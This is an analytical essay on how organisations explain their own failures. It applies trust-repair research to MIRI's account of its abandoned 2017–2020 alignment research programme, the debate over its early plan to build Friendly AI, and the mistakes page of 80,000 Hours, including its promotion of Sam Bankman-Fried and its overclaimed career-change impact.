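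However, on most measures, an applicant whom the board found guilty of dishonesty fared hardly any worse after lying about it than after apologizing at the start. Kim and colleagues suggested that managers might need to create stronger incentives for honesty. An organization facing such an accusation might likewise decide that it had little to lose by denying the accusation, at least if its supporters reacted as these students did.

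The applicant had filed the same incorrect return in every version, and only the reason given for it differed. Many real mistakes are just as open to interpretation. A charity that overstates its results in a fundraising letter could say that it calculated carelessly or that it misled its donors. The experiments suggest that the charity would do better to call the mistake careless and apologize, so readers have reason to check what happened before accepting that label.

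In a 2006 follow-up by Kim and the same three colleagues, 189 students watched the applicant apologize in every version. She repaired trust better by taking the blame herself after a competence failure, but by putting some of the blame on circumstances after an integrity failure, even though people tend to doubt that excuse.

The evidence that an apology helps is less consistent after an integrity failure than after a competence failure. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* describes an experiment with 368 people in which an organization apologized, made an excuse or refused to accept responsibility. People found the apology more credible, which helped repair trust, but it also did some damage that the excuse and the refusal avoided. Fuoli and colleagues found that denial worked better than apology, although they note that specialists in crisis communication have generally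 recommended apologizing.

Kim and colleagues also asked 71 other students to rate the applicant just before and just after they heard the accusation. Compared with those ratings, an apology or denial recovered much of the lost trust but generally not all of it. The students were judging a stranger in a short video. A donor who has followed an organization for ten years has far more evidence to judge by and may react differently.

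These interviews also differ from a mistakes page because the applicant had to respond to the recruiter's accusation. An organization that publishes its own mistakes often tells readers about something they would never have discovered. This should make the admission more impressive, but it also lets the organization leave out whatever it would rather not discuss.

### Patterns to look for in self-assessments

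These findings come from studies of students, athletes and companies, not charities or foundations that publish their failures. They are only hypotheses about the accounts given by organizations such as MIRI, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving. An organization could also fit any of the following patterns for innocent reasons, so readers need to know what evidence would show whether its explanation is self-serving.

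**Admissions mostly concern competence.** If organizations want to protect their readers' trust, they will probably admit bad estimates, slow hiring and missing expertise more readily than misleading claims or broken promises, and describe doubtful cases as errors of skill. But an honest organization would also have few integrity failures to report, so a fairer test is to start from incidents that outsiders have documented and check whether the organization lists them and how it describes them. GiveWell's long-standing entry on the MetaFilter affair is an exception to the pattern, although the affair was already public and GiveWell could hardly have denied it.

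**Organizations may mostly admit errors they have already corrected.** Admitting a solved problem lets an organization show that it is in control, which Lee thought investors rewarded. But a conscientious organization would also try to fix problems as soon as it noticed them, so finding many corrected errors proves little. Stronger evidence would be an organization that knew about a problem for two years and published it only after finding a solution. If an organization disclosed a serious problem and admitted that nobody knew how to solve it, that would count against the hypothesis.

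**Former leaders get more of the blame.** Current leaders have more to lose from criticizing their own decisions than those of their predecessors. Their criticism of predecessors may also be correct, because organizations often replace leaders after things go wrong, and some errors take years to become visible. Readers can look for cases where someone reviewed their own earlier decision, or compare how an organization described a decision before and after the person responsible left. If the criticism became much harsher without any new facts, the change of leadership is a likely reason.

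**External causes appear for failures but not for successes.** An organization that blames bad luck when a project fails should be willing to mention good luck when one succeeds. A grantmaker's best grant may have depended on a talented person happening to apply at the right moment, just as its worst may have depended on an illness. The comparison is fairest within a single document, where the author, audience and date are the same. If the organization expected most of its projects to succeed, Miller and Ross's explanation could still account for the difference. That explanation is much less convincing for a funder that expected most of its grants to fail, because the successes should surprise it more than the failures and make it look harder for unusual causes.

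**Organizations under pressure blame themselves for things they can fix.** This hypothesis follows from Salancik and Meindl's results. It partly conflicts with the previous one because it predicts more self-blame where a simple self-serving account predicts excuses. The type of self-blame therefore matters. "We hired too slowly" leaves the organization's plan intact and gives donors a reason to pay for more staff. "We may have been working on the wrong problem" is harder to explain as an attempt to look in control, because it gives donors a reason to stop paying.

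## MIRI's explanations of its failed research programme

MIRI began the programme in 2017 and stopped treating it as its main effort in December 2020. Its leaders described their hopes for it in November 2018, so readers can compare their later explanation of the failure with what they wrote before they knew the result. But MIRI kept most of the research private, which limits how much outsiders can check.

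### What the programme was for

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent: a computer repeatedly makes slight adjustments to a huge set of numbers so that the system does better at its training task. Nobody designs the mechanisms that emerge, and even the developers find them hard to understand. MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone could align a powerful system built this way, that is, get it to pursue the aims its developers intend. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the start. The new methods did not have to be faster or cheaper than existing ones, but they had to work on a similarly broad range of problems.

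The programme also included work on making parts of an AI's reasoning easy to read, and experiments that put hard alignment problems into software. MIRI had talked in 2015 about branching out once it could support a larger team, and in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* it announced that it was doing so. Its older mathematical research, called Agent Foundations, continued alongside the new work. When Soares wrote in 2020 that a project had largely failed, he meant the new work.

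The immediate aim was what Soares called "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By 20 he could think about it clearly, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could simply learn. He thought that ideas such as "optimization" still needed this kind of work before anyone could safely aim a superhuman AI at a goal.

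Soares expressed high hopes but gave no probability of success. He wrote that the research had opened so many new lines of inquiry that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually help with every basic problem in alignment. He also warned that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it, and that the evidence of progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments backed only by weak demonstrations. That warning is relevant to the later failure because a team that measures its progress mainly by whether its own thinking feels clearer may take a long time to notice that it is stuck.

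### Why MIRI kept the research private

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless it specifically chose to release them. It mainly worried that an insight into how to align AI might also help people build powerful AI sooner. Soares explained this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest and smallest values a calculation could have, which guards against rounding errors but does nothing to make computers faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should publish them widely. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although nobody could have built an image classifier from it alone. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find.

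Soares also believed secrecy helped people think. Researchers had reported shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and they felt freer at closed retreats, where everyone knew discussions would stay private. He also expected secrecy to save MIRI time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. One reader, who had been thinking about the value of focus, called the policy "quite sensible" in *On MIRI's New Research Directions*.

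Soares also listed the drawbacks of secrecy. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get criticism from people elsewhere and to show donors that its work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but predicted that secrecy would still speed up the research significantly overall.

MIRI could have revisited this forecast. In its December 2020 update, MIRI reported slow progress and discussed at some length how living together in the countryside during the pandemic had helped its researchers. It did not assess whether secrecy had helped. Slow progress doesn't show that the policy was a mistake, because the work might have gone even more slowly in public. But the policy was one of the few parts of the programme that outsiders knew about, and MIRI's view of how it had turned out would have been valuable.

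### The three possible causes

Soares used "failure" to mean that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. He left open whether the cause was MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the domain or the theory.

What to try next depends on why the programme failed. If MIRI carried out the work badly, a better team might succeed with the same ideas. If the domain was too difficult, a good team with sound ideas would probably have failed too. If the theory was wrong, more skill or time would not have produced the foundations MIRI wanted.

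Poor implementation is an internal attribution, and the difficulty of the domain is an external one. A flawed theory is harder to classify. MIRI chose the theory, so the failure would be partly its own doing, but the choice was a mistake at the time only if MIRI could reasonably have found the flaw before spending three years on it. Soares gave no examples of any of these explanations. His "implementation failures" might include hiring the wrong people, dividing the work badly or cutting the team off from outside critics, which would need quite different remedies.

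His uncertainty is believable. When experimental software doesn't do what its designers hoped, they may not know whether they wrote it badly, needed another two years or started from a false idea. A leader who mainly wanted to protect his reputation could have simply blamed the difficulty of the problem. Still, readers can't test an explanation that leaves all three causes open.

Soares said he had also lost hope because the work was moving too slowly. MIRI was trying to solve alignment before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. If a project needs another 15 years and its leaders expect AGI in ten, they should probably drop it for something with a chance of finishing in time, even if the theory is sound and the team is excellent. MIRI may therefore have counted some work as a failure only because it would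 have been finished too late.

MIRI was already concerned about the deadline in 2018, however, when Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and that many of his colleagues found short timelines at least plausible. The deadline can explain the change of mind in 2020 only if AGI had come to look closer or the research had gone more slowly than MIRI expected. There is some evidence that the research went slowly. MIRI recalled in December 2020 that it had reported "steady progress" a year earlier, but also disappointment with the concrete results. The 2020 admission therefore looks like the end of a gradual loss of confidence rather than a sudden reversal, although MIRI published no figures for its expected dates or its rate of progress.

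Many people at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory. They thought someone might rescue the projects by correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. This explanation leans towards poor implementation, the most comfortable of the three causes for people who believe in the theory. It also resembles the pattern of organizations blaming themselves for what they can fix. But MIRI did not use this hope to justify carrying on as before. Its leaders turned most of their attention to other plans because a rescue would take time away from finding something better, and some of the staff left.

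### Pessimism about everyone else's approach

MIRI added that its disappointment had not made it less pessimistic about other groups' proposals, and that its next projects were unlikely to resemble popular work elsewhere. A sceptical reader may see an organization that was just wrong about its own work and is still sure that everyone else is wrong too.

MIRI's position is defensible because its doubts about other approaches came from a separate argument, that systems trained by gradient descent are too opaque to align. The failure of an alternative does not make those systems more transparent. If MIRI failed because the whole domain is difficult, its failure is a reason for more pessimism about everyone's chances.

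The case against MIRI's position is that the same people had used much the same theory to decide that their own work on new foundations was promising and that other people's work on existing systems mostly wasn't. If the theory behind the first judgment turned out to be flawed, they should have become less sure of the second.

How much less sure they should be depends on how confident they had been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that MIRI's leaders are good judges of alignment research. If they are good judges, the approaches they favour succeed 20% of the time and those they dismiss succeed 2% of the time. If they are poor judges, favoured approaches succeed 5% of the time and dismissed ones 10%. A dismissed approach then starts with a 6% chance of success. After one favoured approach fails, the chance that they are good judges falls from 50% to about 46% (0.80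 / 1.75), and the dismissed approach's chance rises only to 6.3%. On these numbers, MIRI was right to change its mind very little.

If good judges were instead right about their favoured approach 80% of the time, the same failure would cut the chance that they are good judges to about 17% (0.20 / 1.15) and raise the dismissed approach's chance to 8.6%, an increase of almost half. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the failure shows the whole field to be harder than expected, which would lower that second figure.

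MIRI's inference is therefore defensible if the programme was always unlikely to succeed, and weaker if its leaders expected it to work. The 2018 account supports both readings. Soares wrote only that the research avenues "have a shot", which suggests that success was unlikely, but he also reported that nobody on the team expected the work to die soon. About two years later, it was no longer MIRI's main effort. Even a rough probability from 2018 would have made the inference much easier to judge.

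### Money, timing and what outsiders could check

MIRI published its hopeful account when it was seeking donations and engineers. Soares's post ended with a long appeal for software engineers to apply, and MIRI's fundraiser began four days later. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the new research directions and the fundraiser. MIRI (2018) later reported on its blog that the fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, short of its second target of $1.2 million.

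MIRI published the December 2020 update at a much easier time, when it already had Open Philanthropy's large grant and was not appealing for money. It announced in the update a further $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk. *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* attributes MIRI's long break from fundraising to major support in 2020 and 2021 and to its smaller research ambitions while it reconsidered its strategy.

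MIRI's research went badly between its hopeful 2018 appeal and its later admission, which is enough to explain the change of tone. The change could also reflect MIRI's need for money in 2018 and its secure funding later. That explanation would be more convincing if MIRI had privately lost confidence before the appeal, but nothing suggests that it had. Secure funding did make the admission less risky for MIRI than it would have been for an organization with six months of money left. MIRI still took some risk, because it would have to persuade donors again once it had a new plan.

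Secrecy is a more serious problem than money. An outside researcher checking for poor implementation would want to see the code, the order in which the team tried things and where it got stuck. She would need access to the theory to check it, and she would want to know whether other capable people had tried the same ideas and failed before concluding that the domain was too hard. AI teams that publish their failed experiments let others attempt at least some of these checks, but readers of the 2020 update had only a few sentences about the general nature of the work.

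MIRI had decided on secrecy two years earlier and for other reasons, so nothing suggests that it wanted to hide a failure. Readers still have to take the word of the people who ran the programme, and those people were unsure themselves.

### Earlier admissions

MIRI had admitted large mistakes before, and the earliest was much bigger than its failed research programme. Its founders originally wanted to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would be more moral. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is Rushing Friendly AI Our Best Hope of Preventing Grey Goo*, collects some of Yudkowsky's statements from around that time. He thought humanity had at most a 30% chance of survival and feared a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, so he was not "picky" about what kind of AI arrived first. In 2000 he forecast that his institute would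 succeed in five to 20 years, most likely in about eight to ten.

Yudkowsky dropped this plan by about 2003 and wrote a series of blog posts about it in the autumn of 2008. He described how he had defended the plan after he began to see problems with it, making one small concession after another when he should have started again. He did not blame a lack of information. He concluded that the AI he had wanted to build could have killed everyone.

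This attribution is about as internal as one can be, and the mistake was his own rather than a predecessor's. It also looks like an ex ante mistake, because he could have questioned the link between intelligence and morality at the time without running any experiment. The admission was easier because he had been about 20 when he held these views, and because the story supported what he was teaching in 2008 about how clever people fool themselves and how to stop. A writer who admits an error he has since overcome can gain credibility for his current views.

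The institute made a different kind of admission in response to outside criticism. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, explained on Less Wrong why he did not plan to recommend it to donors. He argued that its plans for AI were dangerous even by its own assumptions, and that it had neglected the option of building AI as a tool that gives people information without acting on its own. He also thought that the institute had achieved little and had exposed itself to too little outside feedback.

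Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director a few months earlier, largely accepted the criticism of its past competence and pointed to improvements. He did not accept the objections about AI, which he considered either wrong or not yet properly answered in the institute's writing. Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply rejecting the argument about tools. The institute thus conceded management faults, most of them from before Muehlhauser took over, and defended its theory. A self-protective organization would respond this way, but so would an honest one that had been badly run and had the right theory, and the exchange alone does not show which it was.

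Karnofsky's point about feedback became more important six years later, when MIRI chose a policy that it knew would reduce outside criticism of its main research. MIRI had a considered reason for doing so.

MIRI's leaders sometimes had different reasons for the same decision. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one of them, evidently Muehlhauser, said his reasons for turning to technical research at the start of 2013 differed somewhat from those of Yudkowsky, whose expectations about the future were more concentrated on particular developments. A later account by either man might therefore be sincere without explaining why the organization as a whole changed course.

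### Was it a mistake to plan on building the AI?

After 2003 MIRI stopped trying to build AI as fast as possible, but it did not give up on building it. Its new aim was "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for superhuman AI with reliably good goals. He summed up the reasoning in a video that went online in 2011, which commenters cite in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

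Muehlhauser was less sure. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he described a compromise with Yudkowsky over its bylaws, under which MIRI would do research, raise awareness and give advice, but would build such an AI only "as necessary".

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that the plan was bad even given what people knew in about 2013. Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, expected MIRI's defenders to reply that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so it was worth a try. He offered five objections that would apply even if alignment had turned out to be easy:

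- MIRI would have relied on its own controversial theory of what makes moral claims true.
- A small team could not have found every hidden safety problem in time.
- The plan would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have trusted that group if they had known about the plan.
- The plan predictably encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

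The objection about hidden problems implies that the team would have been reckless to switch the AI on. A careful team would never have been confident enough to do so, which would have made the plan pointless.

It is hard to accuse Dai of hindsight bias, because he and others objected at the time. In 2004 he suggested that the institute draw attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and explore other approaches, such as increasing human intelligence. A 2013 post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, argued that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to find fully correct solutions to all the philosophical problems it faced, given the poor record of past attempts at such problems. In a debate from the same period, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a critic granted that MIRI would make progress but still thought success unlikely, because MIRI had one chance to get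 the answer right and was racing people with an easier task. Dai has something to gain from reopening an argument in which he now looks right, but his old messages are still available to read.

The researcher Steven Byrnes offered a defence, although he had not been around at the time and described his comment as a quarter devil's advocacy. He thought MIRI's case had always been that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse, so Dai needed to show that there was a better option, not just list the plan's faults. Dai's alternative was to invest in producing more exceptionally intelligent people and to delay AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes replied that extra geniuses would speed up dangerous AI research along with everything else. He also expected someone to build superhuman AI eventually, and most of Dai's objections would then apply to whoever did.

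Another participant argued that MIRI could work on alignment and not build anything unless it succeeded, and that many of its researchers had moved on when the problem proved too hard. Dai doubted that a small, secretive team could know when it had succeeded. He pointed to cryptography, where researchers have sometimes found serious weaknesses in systems years after experts published proofs that they were secure. Anyone in the field could examine those proofs, whereas MIRI's plan required its team to work quickly and in secret.

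The two sides also disagreed about what MIRI had planned. Oliver Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered the strategy as making technical progress, building a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He objected to Dai's original wording, which described a plan to take over the world, and Dai changed it. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions there about using a more limited AI for one drastic act, such as destroying the world's advanced computer chips, to stop others from building dangerous systems. She was unsure how far MIRI expected to do this itself.

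Dai's dilemma is a strong argument against MIRI's plan to build and launch the AI itself, but a much weaker one against doing the research, because the results could have helped a larger and more accountable project or shown that nobody should build the AI. It is therefore consistent to think that the plan to build Friendly AI was a mistake given what was known at the time and that the 2017 programme was a reasonable bet.

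### From MIRI's own errors to the state of the world

These explanations focus less on MIRI's own judgment over time. In 2008 Yudkowsky blamed his own reasoning. In 2020 Soares cited MIRI's implementation and theory as well as the difficulty of the domain. The new mission and strategy that Bourgon published in January 2024 emphasized how little anyone understood about aligning superhuman AI and how quickly companies were building it.

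In its 2024 update, MIRI made policy and communications a higher priority than research and said it would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon said MIRI changed its strategy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction. He acknowledged that the field had made little progress "including at MIRI", but added that most other researchers were working on the wrong questions or assuming away the hard parts. He also repeated the admission that Yudkowsky had been completely wrong about intelligence and morality.

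Bourgon quoted Soares's statement that the 2017 programme had largely failed, but left out the sentence about the three possible causes. Someone who read only the 2024 version would not learn that MIRI had once considered its own implementation a possible reason for the failure. The omission is easy to overstate, because MIRI had left the same sentence out of its brief summary of the 2020 update at the time. A strategy document is also mainly about what to do next, and MIRI's plan did not depend much on which of the three causes was right. Still, after three years, MIRI could have told readers whether it now favoured one of them.

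The account became shorter again when MIRI returned to fundraising. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. By Bourgon's account, the founders spent the first few years trying to speed such AI up, and the main focus from about 2006 to 2012 was building communities. A one-sentence summary of 22 years has to leave things out, but this one omits the attempt to speed up AI, which was the organization's largest error of judgment, and its readers were deciding whether to trust that judgment with their money.

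The appeal set a target of $6 million and raised about $3.4 million, including matched donations. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) called this the strongest fundraising result in the organization's history. In a 2026 statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, MIRI said it had been warning about extinction from superintelligent AI for over two decades. That is consistent with a change of mind in about 2003, and a policy statement need not give a full history. Nevertheless, the public story has become that MIRI was right early and the world was slow to listen.

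That story could be largely true. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, even a well-run programme with a good theory would probably have failed, and its leaders would have been too hard on themselves in 2020. Bourgon wrote that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. If AGI is closer than MIRI thought in 2017, the programme had less time than its planners could have known. MIRI also acted on its new explanation by moving most of its effort out of the field it knew best, although *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* mentions that it still supports a small amount of technical alignment research. One colleague disagreed in a note to the 2024 update, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

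The difficulty of the problem does not rule out the other causes, though. Other groups' failure to solve alignment shows that it is hard, but not whether MIRI's theory was sound or its team well run, since either a good or a bad programme could have failed at a hard problem.

MIRI may also have helped to cause the conduct it blames in the rest of the world, which would make that explanation less external than it appears. Dai notes that Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replied that these were effects of talking about AI and meeting people, not of planning to build it. He doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever seen MIRI as a competitor, and thought they had probably expected it to fail. Separating the publicity from the planning defends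 the plan to build Friendly AI better than it defends MIRI, which chose to do both. Byrnes thought the publicity had probably brought powerful AI closer, while also helping to create the field of AI safety.

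## What 80,000 Hours puts on its list of mistakes

80,000 Hours has publicly admitted dozens of mistakes in its career advice, its research and the running of its office, all smaller than the one large failure MIRI had to explain. It gives a cause and a remedy for most of them.

80,000 Hours arranges its mistakes page by review period, with 2021 and 2022 at the top and June to November 2012 at the bottom. The page has 52 entries, counting seven that the organization grouped together in 2018 as smaller issues. One entry is about its promotion of a businessman later convicted of fraud, and another is about an email with the wrong instructions for claiming a free book.

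In April 2026, 80,000 Hours still introduced its mistakes page as a selection of lessons that it might add to, and readers had to work out from the dates of the entries that the list was about three years old. By August, 80,000 Hours had replaced that introduction with a notice that the page was "no longer actively maintained" and was last updated in early 2023. The notice refers readers to the organization's reviews instead. Because the page is no longer updated, the lack of later entries is no evidence that 80,000 Hours has made fewer mistakes since.

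### Ten entries compared

The ten entries in the table differ widely in size and kind. They are a hand-picked sample, so the proportions in the table are not an estimate for the whole page. The classification is interpretive, and another reader might place some entries differently.

| Entry | Cause given | Wrong at the time? | Cost given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried as a role model (until 2022) | Misplaced trust; 80,000 Hours has since changed its vetting | Called a mistake, without discussion of what staff could have known | None |
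| Advice on biology research (before 2019) | None, beyond being "too sanguine" about the risks | Not discussed | Published research that its author regrets and thinks may help create dangerous technology |
| Overclaimed career changes (2018 review) | Credulity and checks that were not thorough enough | Yes | Impact overstated by a factor of about two |
| Impression of an exclusive AI focus (2017–2019) | None specific | Not discussed | Engaged readers misjudged its priorities; no estimate of the effect on careers |
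| Bar set for AI safety researchers (2017) | Too little research before advising people | Yes | Some people were following outdated advice |
| Removed newsletter sign-up (2019) | Overconfidence, too little analysis, an overstretched employee | Yes | About 40% fewer sign-ups for some eight months |
| Typeform data breach (2018) | A breach at an outside company that 80,000 Hours had decided to keep using | No | Some users affected; no number |
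| Exposed podcast feed (2020) | A false assurance from the hosting company; perhaps too little checking | Unsure | Some people downloaded a rough cut containing material the guest wanted removed |
| Move to the San Francisco Bay Area (2016) | Wrong expectations about hiring; too little weight on where senior staff wanted to live | Perhaps | None for the move itself |
| Missed hiring target (2020) | Low priority for hiring; mistakes in recruitment | Yes, in part | One hire against a target of 2.5; less technical capacity |

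Most of the causes 80,000 Hours gives are internal. Outside companies feature prominently only in the Typeform and podcast entries, where 80,000 Hours also describes its own choices. In four entries, it says the choice was wrong, at least in part, given what staff knew at the time. In one it says the choice was not wrong by that standard, and in the other five it leaves the question open.

The Typeform entry comes closest to giving readers what they need to judge a bad outcome, because it shows what staff knew, what alternative they had and why they rejected it. Typeform hosted some of 80,000 Hours' web forms. In a July 2017 security audit, which outsiders cannot check, staff noted that they were storing sensitive data there without much trust in Typeform's security team. They considered moving to another service but decided that it was not worth the cost. Typeform was breached a year later.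 80,000 Hours does "not think this was a mistake ex ante", though it adds that others might disagree.

In the newsletter entry, 80,000 Hours describes a decision that staff could have tested with data they already had. It removed the sign-up appeal from its homepage in April 2019, believing that the appeal mostly attracted people who would not read the emails. Staff expected fewer subscriptions and monitored the drop, but did not look at engagement for about eight months. They then found that people who had signed up through the appeal opened emails about as often as other subscribers. Peter Hartree, who had removed the appeal, called this an ex ante mistake in his post-mortem. 80,000 Hours adds that managers had already noticed that he had too many responsibilities and perhaps should have acted sooner.

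The entry about safety researchers is one of the few on the list about the content of AI career advice. In early 2018, 80,000 Hours spoke to several important people in the field who thought that aspiring researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. Its career review later used the top ten instead, though 80,000 Hours was still unsure. By then, some of the people it had advised in 2017 were acting on its older recommendations. It did not tell them to change course because it was not confident enough in the new recommendations and thought that a machine learning degree left them with good alternatives. 80,000 Hours concluded that it could have avoided the problem by doing more research before giving the advice. That seems right, since much of the new information came from conversations it could have had a year earlier.

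The entry on the missed hiring target is harder to interpret. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, described the goal of adding 2.5 full-time staff as moderate growth that would leave time to improve existing programmes, so it is hard to blame the miss on an overambitious target. 80,000 Hours partly blames poor prioritization and a search for office staff that put too much weight on experience, but it also says it would rather miss a target than make a mediocre hire. The entry reports one hire in the 2020 accounting year, then mentions another person hired in September 2020 without explaining why she did not count.

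### Bankman-Fried and the biology advice

The two entries with the most serious potential harm contain the least information about how the mistake happened. Until November 2022, 80,000 Hours presented Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. It also interviewed him on its podcast. After FTX collapsed, it removed most references to him but kept his profile and the episode on the site, with notes about what had happened.

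80,000 Hours calls featuring Sam Bankman-Fried so prominently "a mistake we deeply regret". Brenton Mayer, then its interim chief executive, wrote that staff regretted trusting him and were appalled by what they had learned about FTX. Neither statement settles whether anyone could have known better. Fraudsters work hard to look trustworthy, so even careful vetting can miss them. But an organization that holds up a living person as a model for thousands of readers has reason to check him more carefully than an ordinary interviewee. The entry mentions new vetting procedures but does not describe the old ones, so readers cannot tell how careful the original decision was.

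The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* reports that the law firm Mintz later investigated the relationship between FTX and Effective Ventures, the legal entity to which the Centre belonged. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. This finding does only a little to settle whether staff should have made Bankman-Fried a role model, because they could have had good reasons not to without knowing that he was committing a crime.

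Wikipedia's article *80,000 Hours* also lists Bankman-Fried among the organization's significant individual donors. The entry on the mistakes page does not mention any donations, although it links to longer statements elsewhere. Readers would want to know about this financial connection when judging why 80,000 Hours trusted him, though the omission does not show that money influenced the decision to feature him.

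The entry on biology is two sentences long, shorter and less specific than the next entry, which covers three abandoned searches for office space. It describes a one-on-one call before 2019 in which an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some research. The advisee published research to advance their career and came to regret it, fearing that it had laid some of the groundwork for dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours does not explain why the adviser misjudged the risk, whether the adviser could have consulted a biosecurity expert, or what the organization changed afterwards.

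80,000 Hours had good reason to write little about the biology case, since more detail could identify the person or draw attention to the research. It could still have described any new checks on its advisers without doing either. It does deserve some credit for admitting a potentially grave error that outsiders would probably never have discovered, and for doing so without a solution to report.

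### The overclaimed career changes

80,000 Hours said that overclaiming career changes was the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. To judge its success, it counted "plan changes", cases where its help had led someone to change their career plans, and scored each one by how much good it expected the change to do. A change rated 100 was supposed to be worth about ten times as much as one rated 10.

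80,000 Hours used these scores to make large claims about its impact. *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reported more than 130 changes rated 10 over the organization's history. The changes rated 100 mostly involved people moving into more senior positions. The donors and researchers 80,000 Hours asked typically said that getting someone into such a position one to three years sooner was worth over $1 million in extra donations.

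The value of a plan change depends on what the person would have done without 80,000 Hours. Many of the people in its best examples already had friends and contacts in effective altruism who could have encouraged the same move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80,000 Hours thought someone had a 20% chance of making the change anyway, when the true chance was 60%. It would claim 80% of the value but deserve only 40%.

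Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people who made the top plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had claimed twice the impact it had on the plan changes it tracked. 80,000 Hours does not report how many people she spoke to.

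80,000 Hours then reviewed its own scoring. Five changes that it had rated 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It was unsure how far to lower its estimates overall, but thought that its revised method was about as strict as Cotra's. The review also turned up other problems:

- When it helped someone reach a job sooner, it had not properly subtracted the skills and connections the person would have gained in the meantime.
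- Its estimates of what people gave up by changing plans were confused, in a way that probably made its work look more cost-effective.
- Its case studies were often unclear and sounded more optimistic than it intended.
- It had put a lot of effort into a scoring system that many donors did not find useful.

80,000 Hours could have avoided this mistake using information available at the time, because the people involved could be reached and Cotra learned the answer by asking them. It accepted this, writing that its investigations had been "insufficiently skeptical and thorough". In 2019 it spent about one full-time staff year on two new evaluation systems, and it was still introducing one of them when it wrote the entry.

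How much a twofold overestimate matters to a donor depends on how far ahead of the next best charity they thought 80,000 Hours was. A donor who thought it did three times as much good for the same money would still prefer it at 1.5 times. A donor who thought the ratio was 1.5 would now put it at 0.75 and should give elsewhere.

The 2018 review had also admitted a scoring error, but in the opposite direction. Staff had become stricter about what deserved a rating of 10, which made that year's total about 20% too low. They noticed this error themselves, while an outsider found the much larger one that made their results look better. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if people check disappointing figures more closely than pleasing ones.

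Cotra, the outsider, worked for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It has been the largest supporter of 80,000 Hours, giving over $20 million by 2025, according to Wikipedia's *80,000 Hours*. That gave her a good reason to check the claims and made her findings hard for 80,000 Hours to ignore. The entry on the list of mistakes names Cotra and her employer but does not mention the funding, so a reader new to the field might take her work for a favour or an academic exercise.

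Large donors also saw the organization's reviews first. 80,000 Hours prepared its 2018 review in December of that year but waited to publish it until some of its largest donors had replied. It did the same with the next review, which contained the admission (80,000 Hours, 2020). It explained that it wanted other supporters to know its funding position before it asked them for money. That reason is considerate, but small donors still had to rely on a correction that began with a large donor. They could not easily have interviewed the same people, and most claims of this kind are never checked this way.

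Cotra's estimate is also uncertain, because people are often unsure what they would have done in different circumstances and their answers may depend on who is asking. But she had less reason than 80,000 Hours to want a high figure, and the organization's own review supported her general conclusion.

### Too much AI, then too little

The AI entry also began with a mismatch between what 80,000 Hours believed and what others reported. From about 2017 to 2019, the organization gave many readers the impression that it cared about AI and little else. In November 2019, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum described it as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety".

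In early 2020, Mayer asked several highly engaged community members what they thought 80,000 Hours believed, and then asked the staff. The community members thought it valued AI careers two to five times more, relative to other work on the long-term future, than it did. They also thought it wanted a share of the community's labour to go to AI that was about twice as large as the share it actually wanted. The poll was small and informal, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

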